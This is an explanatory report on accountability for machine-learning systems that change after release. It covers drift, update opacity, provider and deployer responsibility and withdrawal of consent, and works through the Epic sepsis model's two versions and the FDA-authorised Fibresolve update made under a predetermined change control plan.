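# Accountability for AI systems that change after release: monitoring, impact assessment and withdrawal of consent

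## What changes after release, and who is answerable

Many AI systems change after release. Developers retrain them on newer data, adapt them to particular customers and replace them with new versions. The people and conditions the systems deal with change too. A bank or hospital that tested a system two years ago may now be running one that behaves quite differently. Accountability for such systems concerns who must explain and answer for their behaviour over time. It includes how those people monitor for errors and unequal treatment of different groups, when they must reassess the system's effects, and what a person can take back after agreeing to the use of their data or to dealing with the system.

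The systems at issue use machine learning. The developer chooses a goal, collects examples and runs a training procedure, which adjusts the numbers inside the model (its parameters) until the outputs fit the examples. No programmer writes the rule that turns an input into an output. Different examples give different parameters, and the philosopher Hatherley (2025) points out in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that the same training data in a different order can produce a substantially different model.

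### One loan model, three versions

In a hypothetical case, a software company fits a model to 50,000 past loans and sells it to a bank. The model estimates an applicant's chance of repayment from their income, debts and credit score, and the bank lends to anyone at 80% or above. Version 1 gives one applicant an 82% chance, so she gets her loan.

Over the next year rents rise sharply. People with the same income and debts have less left at the end of the month, and only 65% of the borrowers to whom the model gives an 82% chance of repaying now repay. The model hasn't changed, but its predictions have become less accurate because of drift, which is a change in the data a system receives or in how its inputs relate to outcomes. Hatherley gives examples from medicine. A hospital replaces its records software, and the same information arrives in a new format. A neighbourhood gentrifies, and the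 mix of patients shifts. A celebrity's diagnosis prompts many more people to see their doctors about a rare disease.

Engineers commonly look for drift by comparing recent inputs with the training data and raising an alarm when the difference passes a set limit. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) describe this method in *Update Opacity* and note that fixed limits often work badly where conditions keep changing. In the rent example, the alarm might never go off, because the incomes and debts on the application forms look the same as before. The bank would then find out months later from missed payments.

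It responds by raising its cut-off to 85%. In the same month it switches to a cheaper supplier of income data, whose figures are after tax where the old ones were before tax. The resulting version 2 has exactly the same parameters as version 1, but an applicant identical to the first one now appears to have a lower income, scores 76% and is refused. The new cut-off alone would have led to her refusal. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore count changes to thresholds, data pipelines and even screen layouts as updates when they alter the outputs or what the outputs mean to users.

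For version 3, the company retrains the model on the loans made since launch. It also fine-tunes two copies, training one a little further on records from only the bank's city branches and the other on records from only its rural branches. Some developers update their models only now and then, as problems come to light. Others monitor constantly but still release updates in separate steps, and a few designs continuously feed new data back into the model.

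Retraining may not correct drift, because the new data depend on the old decisions. The bank learns whether people repaid only if it approved them. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, identifies this as a bias in any model trained only on approved applicants. The study applied such a model to rejected applicants, found that all of them were medium or high risk, and interpreted this as a sign that the original refusals had been suitably cautious. This is weak evidence, because the model's training data included no rejected applicants who might have repaid. In the invented bank, people between 80% and 84% got no loans under version 2. If rents fall and these people become good risks again, version 3's training data will not show it.

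According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), this feedback loop exists only where decisions determine which data come in and the developer then uses those data to train or validate the model. A lender that learned the outcome for every applicant would not have the problem. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes a partial remedy, which is to lend to a few people below the cut-off, down to a fixed floor, to find out whether they repay. Its analysis shows that without such trials, cut-offs can settle too high and shut out members of minority groups. The trials cost money because some of these borrowers will default.

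Lending decisions can also change borrowers' credit scores, which then affect later decisions. In the lending example in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), repayment raises a person's credit score, default lowers it and a refusal doesn't change it. Suppose repaying adds 20 points and defaulting takes away 60. A borrower whose chance of repaying is *p* can then expect a change of 20*p* − 60(1 − *p*) points, which is positive only when *p* is above 75%. The bank approved people whose chance of repaying it put at 82%, but their real chance had dropped to 65%, so they lost an average of 8 points. Their next application, to this bank or another, starts from the lower score. *FairSense* (2025) applies the same mechanism to groups. A lending model that approves two groups at equal rates at launch can become unfair later as one group's scores fall. How fast that happens depends on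 details such as the size of the penalty for default, and designers have trouble foreseeing the combined effect.

### Update opacity

Hatherley introduced the term "update opacity" for cases where even expert users cannot, on inspection, explain why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. Suppose a loan officer has worked with version 1 for a year and knows roughly when to trust it. Last spring it approved an application, and today the updated model refused another with identical figures. The second customer wants to know why, and the officer cannot explain the difference.

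The older complaint that AI models are black boxes is about a single version at a single time. Existing tools can identify the factors behind today's refusal, but not what has changed since the spring. With version 2, an explanation exists (a new cut-off, a new supplier) and somebody only has to pass it on, but with version 3 there may be nobody at the bank or the software company who can give one. Ferrario and Hatherley add the common case in between, where the information is in technical documents that a user has no time to read or lacks the training to understand.

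People change their minds too, and medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing the reasons. Hatherley accepts that these changes also cause trouble, and cites the confusion over shifting advice on protective equipment early in the COVID-19 pandemic. But a colleague can answer questions about a change of view, and affects far fewer decisions than an AI system used across a country.

A system's outputs can also differ between places at the same time. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, call change over time diachronic and differences between sites synchronic. If two hospitals each update their copy of a diagnostic system on their own patients' records, a doctor who works at both may enter the same symptoms and get different diagnoses. The bank's city and rural copies could diverge in the same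 way. A regulator would then have to monitor every copy, which would be expensive. Federated learning can keep the copies identical by training them jointly while each hospital's records stay on site. But the shared model may serve a particular hospital, or a minority of patients, worse than a local one would.

An update can raise a system's overall accuracy and still introduce new mistakes. One measure of this, which Hatherley takes from Bansal and colleagues, is the compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose version 1 is right on 900 of 1,000 test cases and version 3 on 930. If version 3 is still right on 855 of those 900, compatibility is 95%, and officers who had learned to trust the system on the other 45 should no longer do so. Bansal and colleagues found that the joint accuracy of people and model dropped after updates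 of this sort and recovered only as the users adjusted.

Ferrario and Hatherley argue against telling users about every update, because the few changes that matter would get lost among the many that do not. Telling users nothing leaves them relying on a system that has changed without their knowledge, and stopping updates leaves the model to drift. Ferrario and Hatherley propose setting limits in advance and requiring disclosure to affected users when a change exceeds them. They concede that no single method determines where to set those limits, so someone has to choose them.

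### Who answers

This report refers to four parties throughout. The provider, here the software company, develops the system or has it developed, and releases it under its own name. The deployer, here the bank, uses the system in its own work. A regulator sets and enforces the rules. The affected person is someone the system is used on, such as a loan applicant, patient or job-seeker, who may never have heard of the provider.

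*Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), published by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) after a public consultation, argues that both the provider and the deployer should be accountable. It reasons that the provider, which NTIA calls the "developer", makes the critical early choices and knows things about the model that nobody else does. It adds that real effects depend on where and how the deployer uses the system, and that some risks appear only then. The roles can overlap. A deployer that fine-tunes a model becomes a developer of the result, so the bank would have taken on part of the provider's role if it had made its own rural copy.

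Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody to blame. He reasons that we can fairly blame people only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act otherwise. If an ordinary machine does what its operating manual describes, the operator answers for the consequences, and if it does something else, the manufacturer does. A machine that learns in use has no such fixed description. Matthias imagines an office lift that keeps adjusting its settings to the traffic in the building. It strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a good deal of money. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have predicted this, because the settings came from the building's traffic. Better engineering cannot remove such errors, because a machine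 of this type learns by trial and error. Matthias thought society would not give these machines up, and so would have to face cases in which blaming anyone is unjust.

In a footnote he allows that the manufacturer might still answer for selling such lifts without proper warning of their dangers. Most replies likewise start from the choices people made before the machine went wrong. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control at that moment, but he can be held responsible because he knew the risk, weighed it and set out anyway. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, make the same point about someone who does wrong while drunk and could have stayed sober. They see the real problem as a "control gap" in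 the machine itself. The machine has causal control over what it does, but lacks the moral control (the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them) that it ought to have or at least imitate. They argue for a duty to close such gaps, for instance through human control or safety engineering.

The two sides disagree about whether knowing the odds is enough to make someone responsible. Matthias thought it was not, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best guarantees nothing about any one of them and so doesn't help assign responsibility. But the driver also knows only the odds, and few people would excuse him, so the reply seems right on this point. Its limit, conceded in the handbook chapter, is that a gap in responsibility may remain where nobody foresaw the harm and nobody should have.

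Lawyers reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would ignore what a program intended and hold the organisations behind it to a standard of reasonable care. This standard covers design, maintenance and the decision to use AI at all, and designers of generative systems would also have to keep updating them as new problems appear. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, traces a chain of human choices from the goal of training through to use, and places a duty of care on everyone along it, including after release. He concedes that blame is hard to divide when one company trains a model, another fine-tunes it and a third deploys it, that a victim can rarely prove fault inside an opaque model, and that product liability law requires a defect at the time of sale, though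 the problem may have arisen later. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that an organisation can profit from a system's autonomous acts and escape liability because no existing doctrine fits, or that the nearest employee can be blamed despite having had little control. It proposes assigning responsibility according to outcomes and who had control beforehand, rather than by tracing causes. The provider or the deployer would then often be responsible.

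The lift in Matthias's example adjusts itself continually, whereas the loan model changed when someone raised a cut-off, signed with a new supplier or shipped version 3. Each of those decisions has a date and usually a name attached. Nobody decides that drift will happen, but keeping the same model once the missed payments are on the bank's books is a decision. The moral gap is therefore narrower than Matthias feared for systems that change by separate updates. It is harder to solve the problems Hilbert raises, which are how to divide the blame among several organisations and how to prove what went wrong.

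### Two consents

People affected by the model are involved mostly through consent, which can mean two separate agreements. A borrower may agree to let the company use her repayment record to train version 3, and she may also agree to let the model assess her application. Either agreement can exist without the other. The training data may include the record of someone who closed her account years ago, and the model can assess a new customer whose record was never used to train it.

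Taking back the data is technically hard. The bank can delete her row from its database in an afternoon, but that row and thousands of others together shaped the parameters of version 3, so the company can't remove its influence by deleting a particular parameter. It would have to retrain the model without her record or use machine unlearning, a set of techniques for removing the influence of chosen data without retraining from scratch. It would have to do the same for the city and rural copies.

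A person who refuses to deal with the system needs an alternative, such as a loan officer who decides without the model, but there is nothing to delete. The refusal affects only later decisions, so a loan denied last month stays denied unless someone reopens the case. The withdrawal achieves nothing if the officer quietly consults the model's estimate.

Updates call this second consent into question in particular, because the version a person agreed to may no longer exist. Hatherley and Sparrow describe a patient who returns to a clinic for treatment guided by a continually learning system and faces different risks from those on the first visit, which the manufacturer may be unable to specify. They limit this concern to systems that help deliver treatment, such as surgical robots, since doctors do not normally have to tell patients what technology informed their advice. A year later Hatherley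 (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, described the opposite view, that doctors must disclose their use of machine learning, as commonly accepted. *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research* goes further and argues that patients whose treatment involves continuous learning should count as research subjects.

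Any system that changes in use raises four questions. Is the provider or the deployer answerable for it, and for which version? What is monitored once it is running, and does that include how it treats different groups? Is a new assessment triggered by a scheduled date, a fall in accuracy, or a change large enough to count as a "substantial modification" in EU law? Can a person withdraw their data, their agreement to deal with the system, or neither?

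## The Epic sepsis model: one product, two versions, hundreds of hospitals

Epic Systems is an American company whose patient-record software has about two-fifths of the US inpatient market. In 2018 it added a model to that software to warn staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. Sepsis is hard to recognise early, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a 4% increase in mortality for each hour's delay in treatment. The paper calls Epic's model perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care.

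Version 1 was a penalised logistic regression. This type of model multiplies each input, such as a blood pressure reading or a lab result, by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. "Penalised" means that training discourages large weights, so the model relies less on quirks of the training data. Every 15 minutes the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and the hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert.

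### Version 1 outside Epic's test sites

Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of between 0.76 and 0.83 for version 1. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A value of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0.5 means it is no better than chance. The AUROC doesn't depend on the alert threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing studies, but it doesn't measure how many of a ward's alerts will be right.

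In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Across 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, the model's AUROC was 0.63. With the alert threshold at 6, it flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case.

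Epic, which had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, disputed the findings. It said the researchers had tested a "hypothetical configuration" with a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team but not attending doctors and nurses. It also said that each health system must set its own thresholds, and that the model would probably have picked up 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Jercich reports this reply in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* and notes that a threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range. The point about the 183 patients is fair, but a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms at the expense of missing more than 67% of cases, and changing the threshold would not change the model's AUROC of 0.63.

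Singh attributed the gap between the two sets of results to how Epic defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh thought this definition wasn't the useful one, but he did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis.

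Michigan researchers later tested how well version 1 predicted sepsis before doctors acted. Its accuracy was 62% on data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis and 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) compares the model's performance before tests or treatment to a coin toss. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected doctors' existing concerns about the patient. Epic replied that other organisations, using the same model with different workflows, had published evidence of better patient outcomes. Both the Michigan results and Epic's claim could be true, since outcomes also depend on how staff respond to an alert.

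Results also varied between hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, list AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 for version 1 at nine hospitals in one study, and calculate a pooled AUROC of 0.65 across 11 sites. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in places with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* cites an analysis by the health news site STAT that found a significant drop in the model's predictive value over time, a sign of drift.

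### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in November 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a long sequence of small decision trees that each sort patients by a few yes-or-no questions. Each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported, citing company documents, that Epic also adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset and began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it.

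*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Each system had fine-tuned the model on its own past patients. Version 2 triggered the live alerts while version 1 ran in the background, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. They identified sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require signs of organ dysfunction around the time clinicians take a culture and give antibiotics.

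To compare the sites, the researchers found the threshold at which the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases at each one, a share known as its sensitivity. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom the model does not flag, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who develop sepsis.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | Sepsis incidence | Positive predictive value |
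|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 0.83 | 4.1% | 0.13 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 0.88 | 6.4% | 0.26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 0.94 | 3.5% | 0.25 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 0.96 | 1.8% | 0.20 |

Version 2 outperformed version 1 on every measure at every site. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 0.07 to 0.14. Version 1 had performed poorly at Michigan when researchers counted only scores from before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. Under the same restriction, version 2 still had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90.

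In calculating the 60%, Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a complete blood count, which version 2 needs to give reliable scores that early. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If they count as missed, the share caught at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%.

Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting infections patients already have on arrival than those that develop in hospital, where cases are more complex. This would explain its weaker results at Michigan and Oregon, which are specialist referral centres. The mix of patients can also inflate a model's AUROC. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained copy of version 2 at Mass General Brigham in the Boston area and found an AUROC of 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Two-thirds of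 all encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and very few of those patients had sepsis.

The alert burden remained high. For each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts. Over the whole hospital stay, the figure was four to eight. Silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one reduced their number but did not make them more accurate.

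Wong and colleagues also audited the model's fairness by age, sex, race and ethnicity. They found that its performance in each group closely followed how common sepsis was in that group. For each group they reported the incidence of sepsis, the typical scores and the AUROC, but these can hide differences in who gets an alert. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 without local tuning at three hospitals near Boston. With a single threshold of 25, it caught 67% of sepsis cases among patients over 69 but only 35% among those under 34, even though the AUROC was higher in the younger group. The younger group had only 54 sepsis cases, so the 35% is a rough estimate. The share caught varied much less across racial groups, from 57% to 63%.

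### Why hospitals cannot copy each other's settings

Michigan's row in the table shows how a fairly good model can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10,000 patients come through the hospital. At an incidence of 4.1%, 410 of them develop sepsis, and with a sensitivity of 0.60 the model flags 246 of those. The other 9,590 don't develop sepsis, but with a specificity of 0.83 the model wrongly flags 17% of them, or about 1,630 people. Of the 1,876 patients flagged, 246 have sepsis:

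Positive predictive value = 246 ÷ (246 + 1,630) ≈ 0.13

If the model had the same sensitivity and specificity at a hospital with MetroHealth's incidence of 1.8%, it would correctly flag 108 patients and wrongly flag about 1,669. The positive predictive value would drop to 0.06, less than half of Michigan's, with no change in the model.

Sensitivity and specificity also change in practice. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, and Emory needed 37. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's. A score of 30 doesn't mean the same thing at hospitals that have each tuned their own copy, and Dutta and colleagues note that even at a single site, a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Epic suggested a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation but left the final choice to each health system.

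The results of a hospital's local test depend on how it defines sepsis and which scores it counts. Mass General Brigham's copy of the model had an AUROC of 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers applied. Tuttle and colleagues got 0.86 by the usual method, which uses each patient's peak score. They took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest in the whole stay for everyone else. They then checked the scores hour by hour, as staff would receive them, against whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. When they also muted alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later correct ones. Local tuning might have improved these figures, but a hospital that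 looked only at the 0.86 would have expected a much more useful tool.

### Monitoring a model that changes the treatment

Before launch, a hospital can run the model silently, without showing staff the scores, so the scores cannot influence care. Mass General Brigham did this for more than five months in 2024, and Dutta and colleagues found no drift in the weekly AUROC.

Once alerts go live, they change how doctors treat patients, which changes the outcome label, the record of whether the patient developed the condition. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would become seriously ill without treatment. Doctors treat them early and 20 of the 40 stay well. The records show 20 correct alerts instead of 40, so the measured positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 20% when it should be 40%. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive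 Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a model whose true accuracy never changed. When alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the measured positive predictive value was off by about 65%. A hospital that relied on such a figure might retrain or switch off a model that was helping patients.

Sepsis alerts can also have the opposite effect and make a model look more accurate than it is. A patient counts as a Sepsis-3 case only if clinicians take a culture and give antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do both. The patient may then be counted as a correct prediction partly because of the alert. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, but they think the effect was small because the rate of sepsis did not change significantly after version 2 went live and the hospitals already had alerts from version 1. Running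 both versions silently would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for care. The effect would favour whichever version is live, so version 2's lead over version 1 may be somewhat smaller than it looks.

The same definition limits the fairness audit, because a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected or treated is not counted as a case. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, the records will not show it.

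One of several remedies researchers have proposed is to hide the scores for a random group of patients and measure accuracy on that group, whose treatment the scores could not have influenced. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) examines the ethical problem with this. If the alerts help, patients in the hidden group lose that help, and the objection becomes stronger as alerts become part of normal care.

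It could instead check only untreated patients, since treatment has not altered their outcomes. But the patients doctors leave untreated are mostly those the model scored low, and Feng (2022) warns that monitoring this unusual group can raise false alarms about the model. Tracking deaths or other outcomes avoids the labelling problem, but Ansari and colleagues note that outcomes may fail to improve because doctors ignore the alerts, or may improve because of the season.

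Ansari and colleagues propose estimating what would have happened without the model. The hospital works out how much the treatment lowers the risk of the bad outcome and how many more patients receive it than before launch. Suppose the model flags 200 of 1,000 patients, and 30 of the 200 have the bad outcome, so the measured positive predictive value is 15%. Before launch, doctors treated 100 patients in 1,000. They now treat 150, and treatment lowers the risk by 40 percentage points, so the 50 extra treatments have prevented about 20 bad outcomes. Adding these back gives 50 correct alerts out of 200, and a true value of 25%.

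In their simulations, this correction closely tracked the model's real accuracy. But it depends on a good estimate of the treatment's effect, and nobody can fully test whether some unmeasured difference between treated and untreated patients has distorted that estimate. The correction also assumes one prediction per patient, whereas Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes. The method would need further development before a hospital could use it on the sepsis model.

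Stable accuracy doesn't prove that a model is safe either. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will die, and doctors treat them less actively as a result. More of them die, and the model appears accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses cases like this and also finds that a decline in measured accuracy can indicate that a model is doing good.

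### Vendor or hospital

Epic is the provider of the sepsis model and the hospitals are its deployers, but local tuning makes the two roles harder to separate. At Mass General Brigham, Epic fixed the type of model, its inputs and its training settings. The hospital system matched the inputs to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 encounters. If the locally trained model misses a case, the cause might be Epic's design, the hospital's data or the alert threshold.

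Epic has consistently left local tuning and validation to its customers. After Patel and colleagues published their pooled results in 2026, the company said in a statement reported in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models, that the current sepsis model has built-in tools for local tuning, and that it already advises local validation. The advice is sound, and the results from the four health systems support it, but Wong and colleagues observe that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them.

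The advice is also hard for some hospitals to follow. Epic recommends tuning version 2 on at least 35,000 encounters. Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals together had about 11,200 in five and a half months, so one of them alone would need nearly three years to collect enough.

Epic released both versions of its sepsis model before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised any AI sepsis software. The first such product the FDA authorised was the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which is not made by Epic, according to *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* (2024). Neither Epic version therefore launched with the agency's authorisation or with a predetermined change control plan, under which the FDA approves specified changes in advance. The law professor Price points out in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that hospitals that find a problem have no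 obvious way to tell others about it.

It seems reasonable to hold Epic accountable for what only Epic could decide, such as the original definition of sepsis, the choice of inputs and the accuracy figures it gave to customers. The hospital chose the threshold and decided whether to test the model on its own patients, so it should be accountable for those decisions. Epic and the hospital share responsibility for tuning, but the hospital can do its part only if Epic gives it enough information about the model.

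Some hospitals switched off version 1 because it produced so many alerts, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. In August 2025, Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using version 2 and that more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. Some of these may have had good local results, since version 1 reached an AUROC of 0.84 at one of the four health systems. But four years had passed since the Michigan study and almost three since Epic released a replacement, so any hospital that still relied on version 1 without having tested it had chosen to do so, and Epic had chosen to keep supplying it.

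## Fibresolve: a medical AI updated under a plan approved in advance

Epic released both versions of its sepsis model without FDA authorisation. Imvaria, a company in Berkeley, California, obtained FDA authorisation for Fibresolve, software that analyses chest CT scans to help specialists diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF). IPF scars the lungs, and doctors must distinguish it from more than 200 related diseases that need different treatment. When scans are inconclusive, doctors may cut out a piece of lung for testing, an operation that some patients do not survive. Fibresolve reports either "suggestive of IPF" or "inconclusive".

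The FDA authorised version 1 in 2024. Version 2 needed no new application, because Imvaria made it under a predetermined change control plan that the agency had already approved.

### What the plan contains

American device makers must normally apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA proposed an alternative for machine learning in 2019, and in December 2022 Congress gave it a legal basis by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A maker needs no new application for a change that is consistent with an approved plan. (The EU's AI Act also makes an exception for changes planned in advance.)

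FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what the agency expects. The FDA replaced this guidance in August 2025 with a version of the same title, and the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe the same three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change. It states whether software or people will carry out the change, whether every site will get the same version, and how often updates will come.
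- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It fixes the pass marks in advance. If an update fails for good, the maker records the failure and does not release it.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, first separately and then for all the changes together.

The FDA gives the example of an intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. After retraining, the model can predict instability before it begins. The maker must apply again to advertise this, because the plan covered only detection. In another example, a maker carries out a planned change but has to judge the results against a different reference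 standard from the one in the protocol, so it must also apply again.

Changes must stay within the device's intended use, and changing the plan itself generally requires a new application. A maker that departs from its plan risks having its product seized.

The FDA recommends that the label tell users that the device has a plan and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the maker should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. The agency also asks makers to consider whether users can refuse an update, whether devices can be returned to an earlier version, and whether the maker will rerun past patients' data and tell those patients if the new result differs in a way that matters to their care. Telling patients would reduce update opacity for them, since they rarely see a device's label, but the guidance is not binding.

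Under a plan, the maker still produces the test results it would otherwise have sent to the FDA, but keeps them in its own files. The maker decides whether the update passed, using a method the FDA has already approved.

### What Imvaria changed

FDA records suggest that the plan was added after Fibresolve's original authorisation. The agency's review of version 1 does not mention a plan, and a clearance letter dated 7 November treats it as an addition to the device (FDA, 2025). *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the plan as part of the original authorisation. The plan permits three types of change: a new model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs alongside the scan.

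Version 1 uses only the CT scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network, a vision transformer, which relates every region of the scan to every other. This network also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath). The software combines the outputs of the two networks. If any of these three measurements is missing, it uses version 1 instead.

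Version 1 therefore remains in use within version 2, and a patient's result may depend on whether a breathing test was recorded. In the company's study, 29 of the 300 patients had no recorded breathing test. According to the FDA's summary, the software displays the inputs that contributed to a result, which should let a doctor see which version produced it.

The FDA had doubts about version 1. Its *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* rejected the logic of Imvaria's main tests. The company had compared Fibresolve's sensitivity with that of an expert panel that followed strict criteria and so diagnosed few cases, but had compared its specificity with a fixed figure of 80%. Both choices favoured the device, whose specificity of 87% was well below the panel's 96%. The reviewers still found a "small probable benefit", and required a further study after release because the test scans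 dated from 2005 to 2018 and might not represent modern equipment. A finding that version 2 is about as good as version 1 leaves these doubts unresolved.

### Testing whether the update is worse

Imvaria ran both versions on the 300 patients it had used to test version 1. Specialists had settled each diagnosis using all the available evidence, which included lung tissue in 94.7% of cases. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the study.

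| Patients | Result | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | IPF cases caught | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| All 300 | Other patients not flagged | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |
| 137 with thin-slice scans | IPF cases caught | 22 of 40 (55.0%) | 23 of 40 (57.5%) |
| 137 with thin-slice scans | Other patients not flagged | 80 of 97 (82.5%) | 82 of 97 (84.5%) |

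Version 2 caught three more cases of IPF and raised three fewer false alarms. The two versions disagreed on about 10 patients, and judging by the totals, version 2 was right on eight of these and version 1 on two. Version 2 correctly classified 220 of the 222 patients that version 1 had classified correctly, a compatibility score of 99%, so doctors who had learned when to trust version 1 would have little to relearn.

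The researchers used a non-inferiority test to check whether version 2 could be worse than the earlier version by more than an agreed margin of 10 percentage points, rather than whether it was better, as an ordinary statistical test would. The sensitivity of version 2 was 3.6 points higher. To estimate how much of this difference might be due to chance, they drew 3,000 random samples from their patients, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the difference each time. This gave a 95% confidence interval of −1.2 to +9.1 points.

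The lower end, −1.2, is above −10, so version 2 passed. It is also below zero, so the study does not show that version 2 is better. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement was modest and not statistically significant. Testing both versions on the same patients made the test more precise, since neither version could benefit from easier cases.

The 10-point margin was generous. A true loss of that size would lower sensitivity from 41% to 31%, and doctors would lose about a quarter of the correct IPF flags that version 1 gave them. The company based the margin on the lower end of version 1's confidence interval, 31.0%. That interval was wide because only 83 patients had the disease. With four times as many, it would have been about half as wide, and the same reasoning would have produced a margin of about 5 points. The small size of the original study therefore allowed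 the update a larger loss in sensitivity. A better method would start from the number of missed cases that doctors and patients would accept in return for the update's benefits.

The published interval was also calculated from all 300 patients, but the FDA authorised Fibresolve only for scans with slices of 3 mm or less, which 137 of them had. Among those 137, version 2 detected one more case than version 1, too small a difference to support any conclusion about sensitivity.

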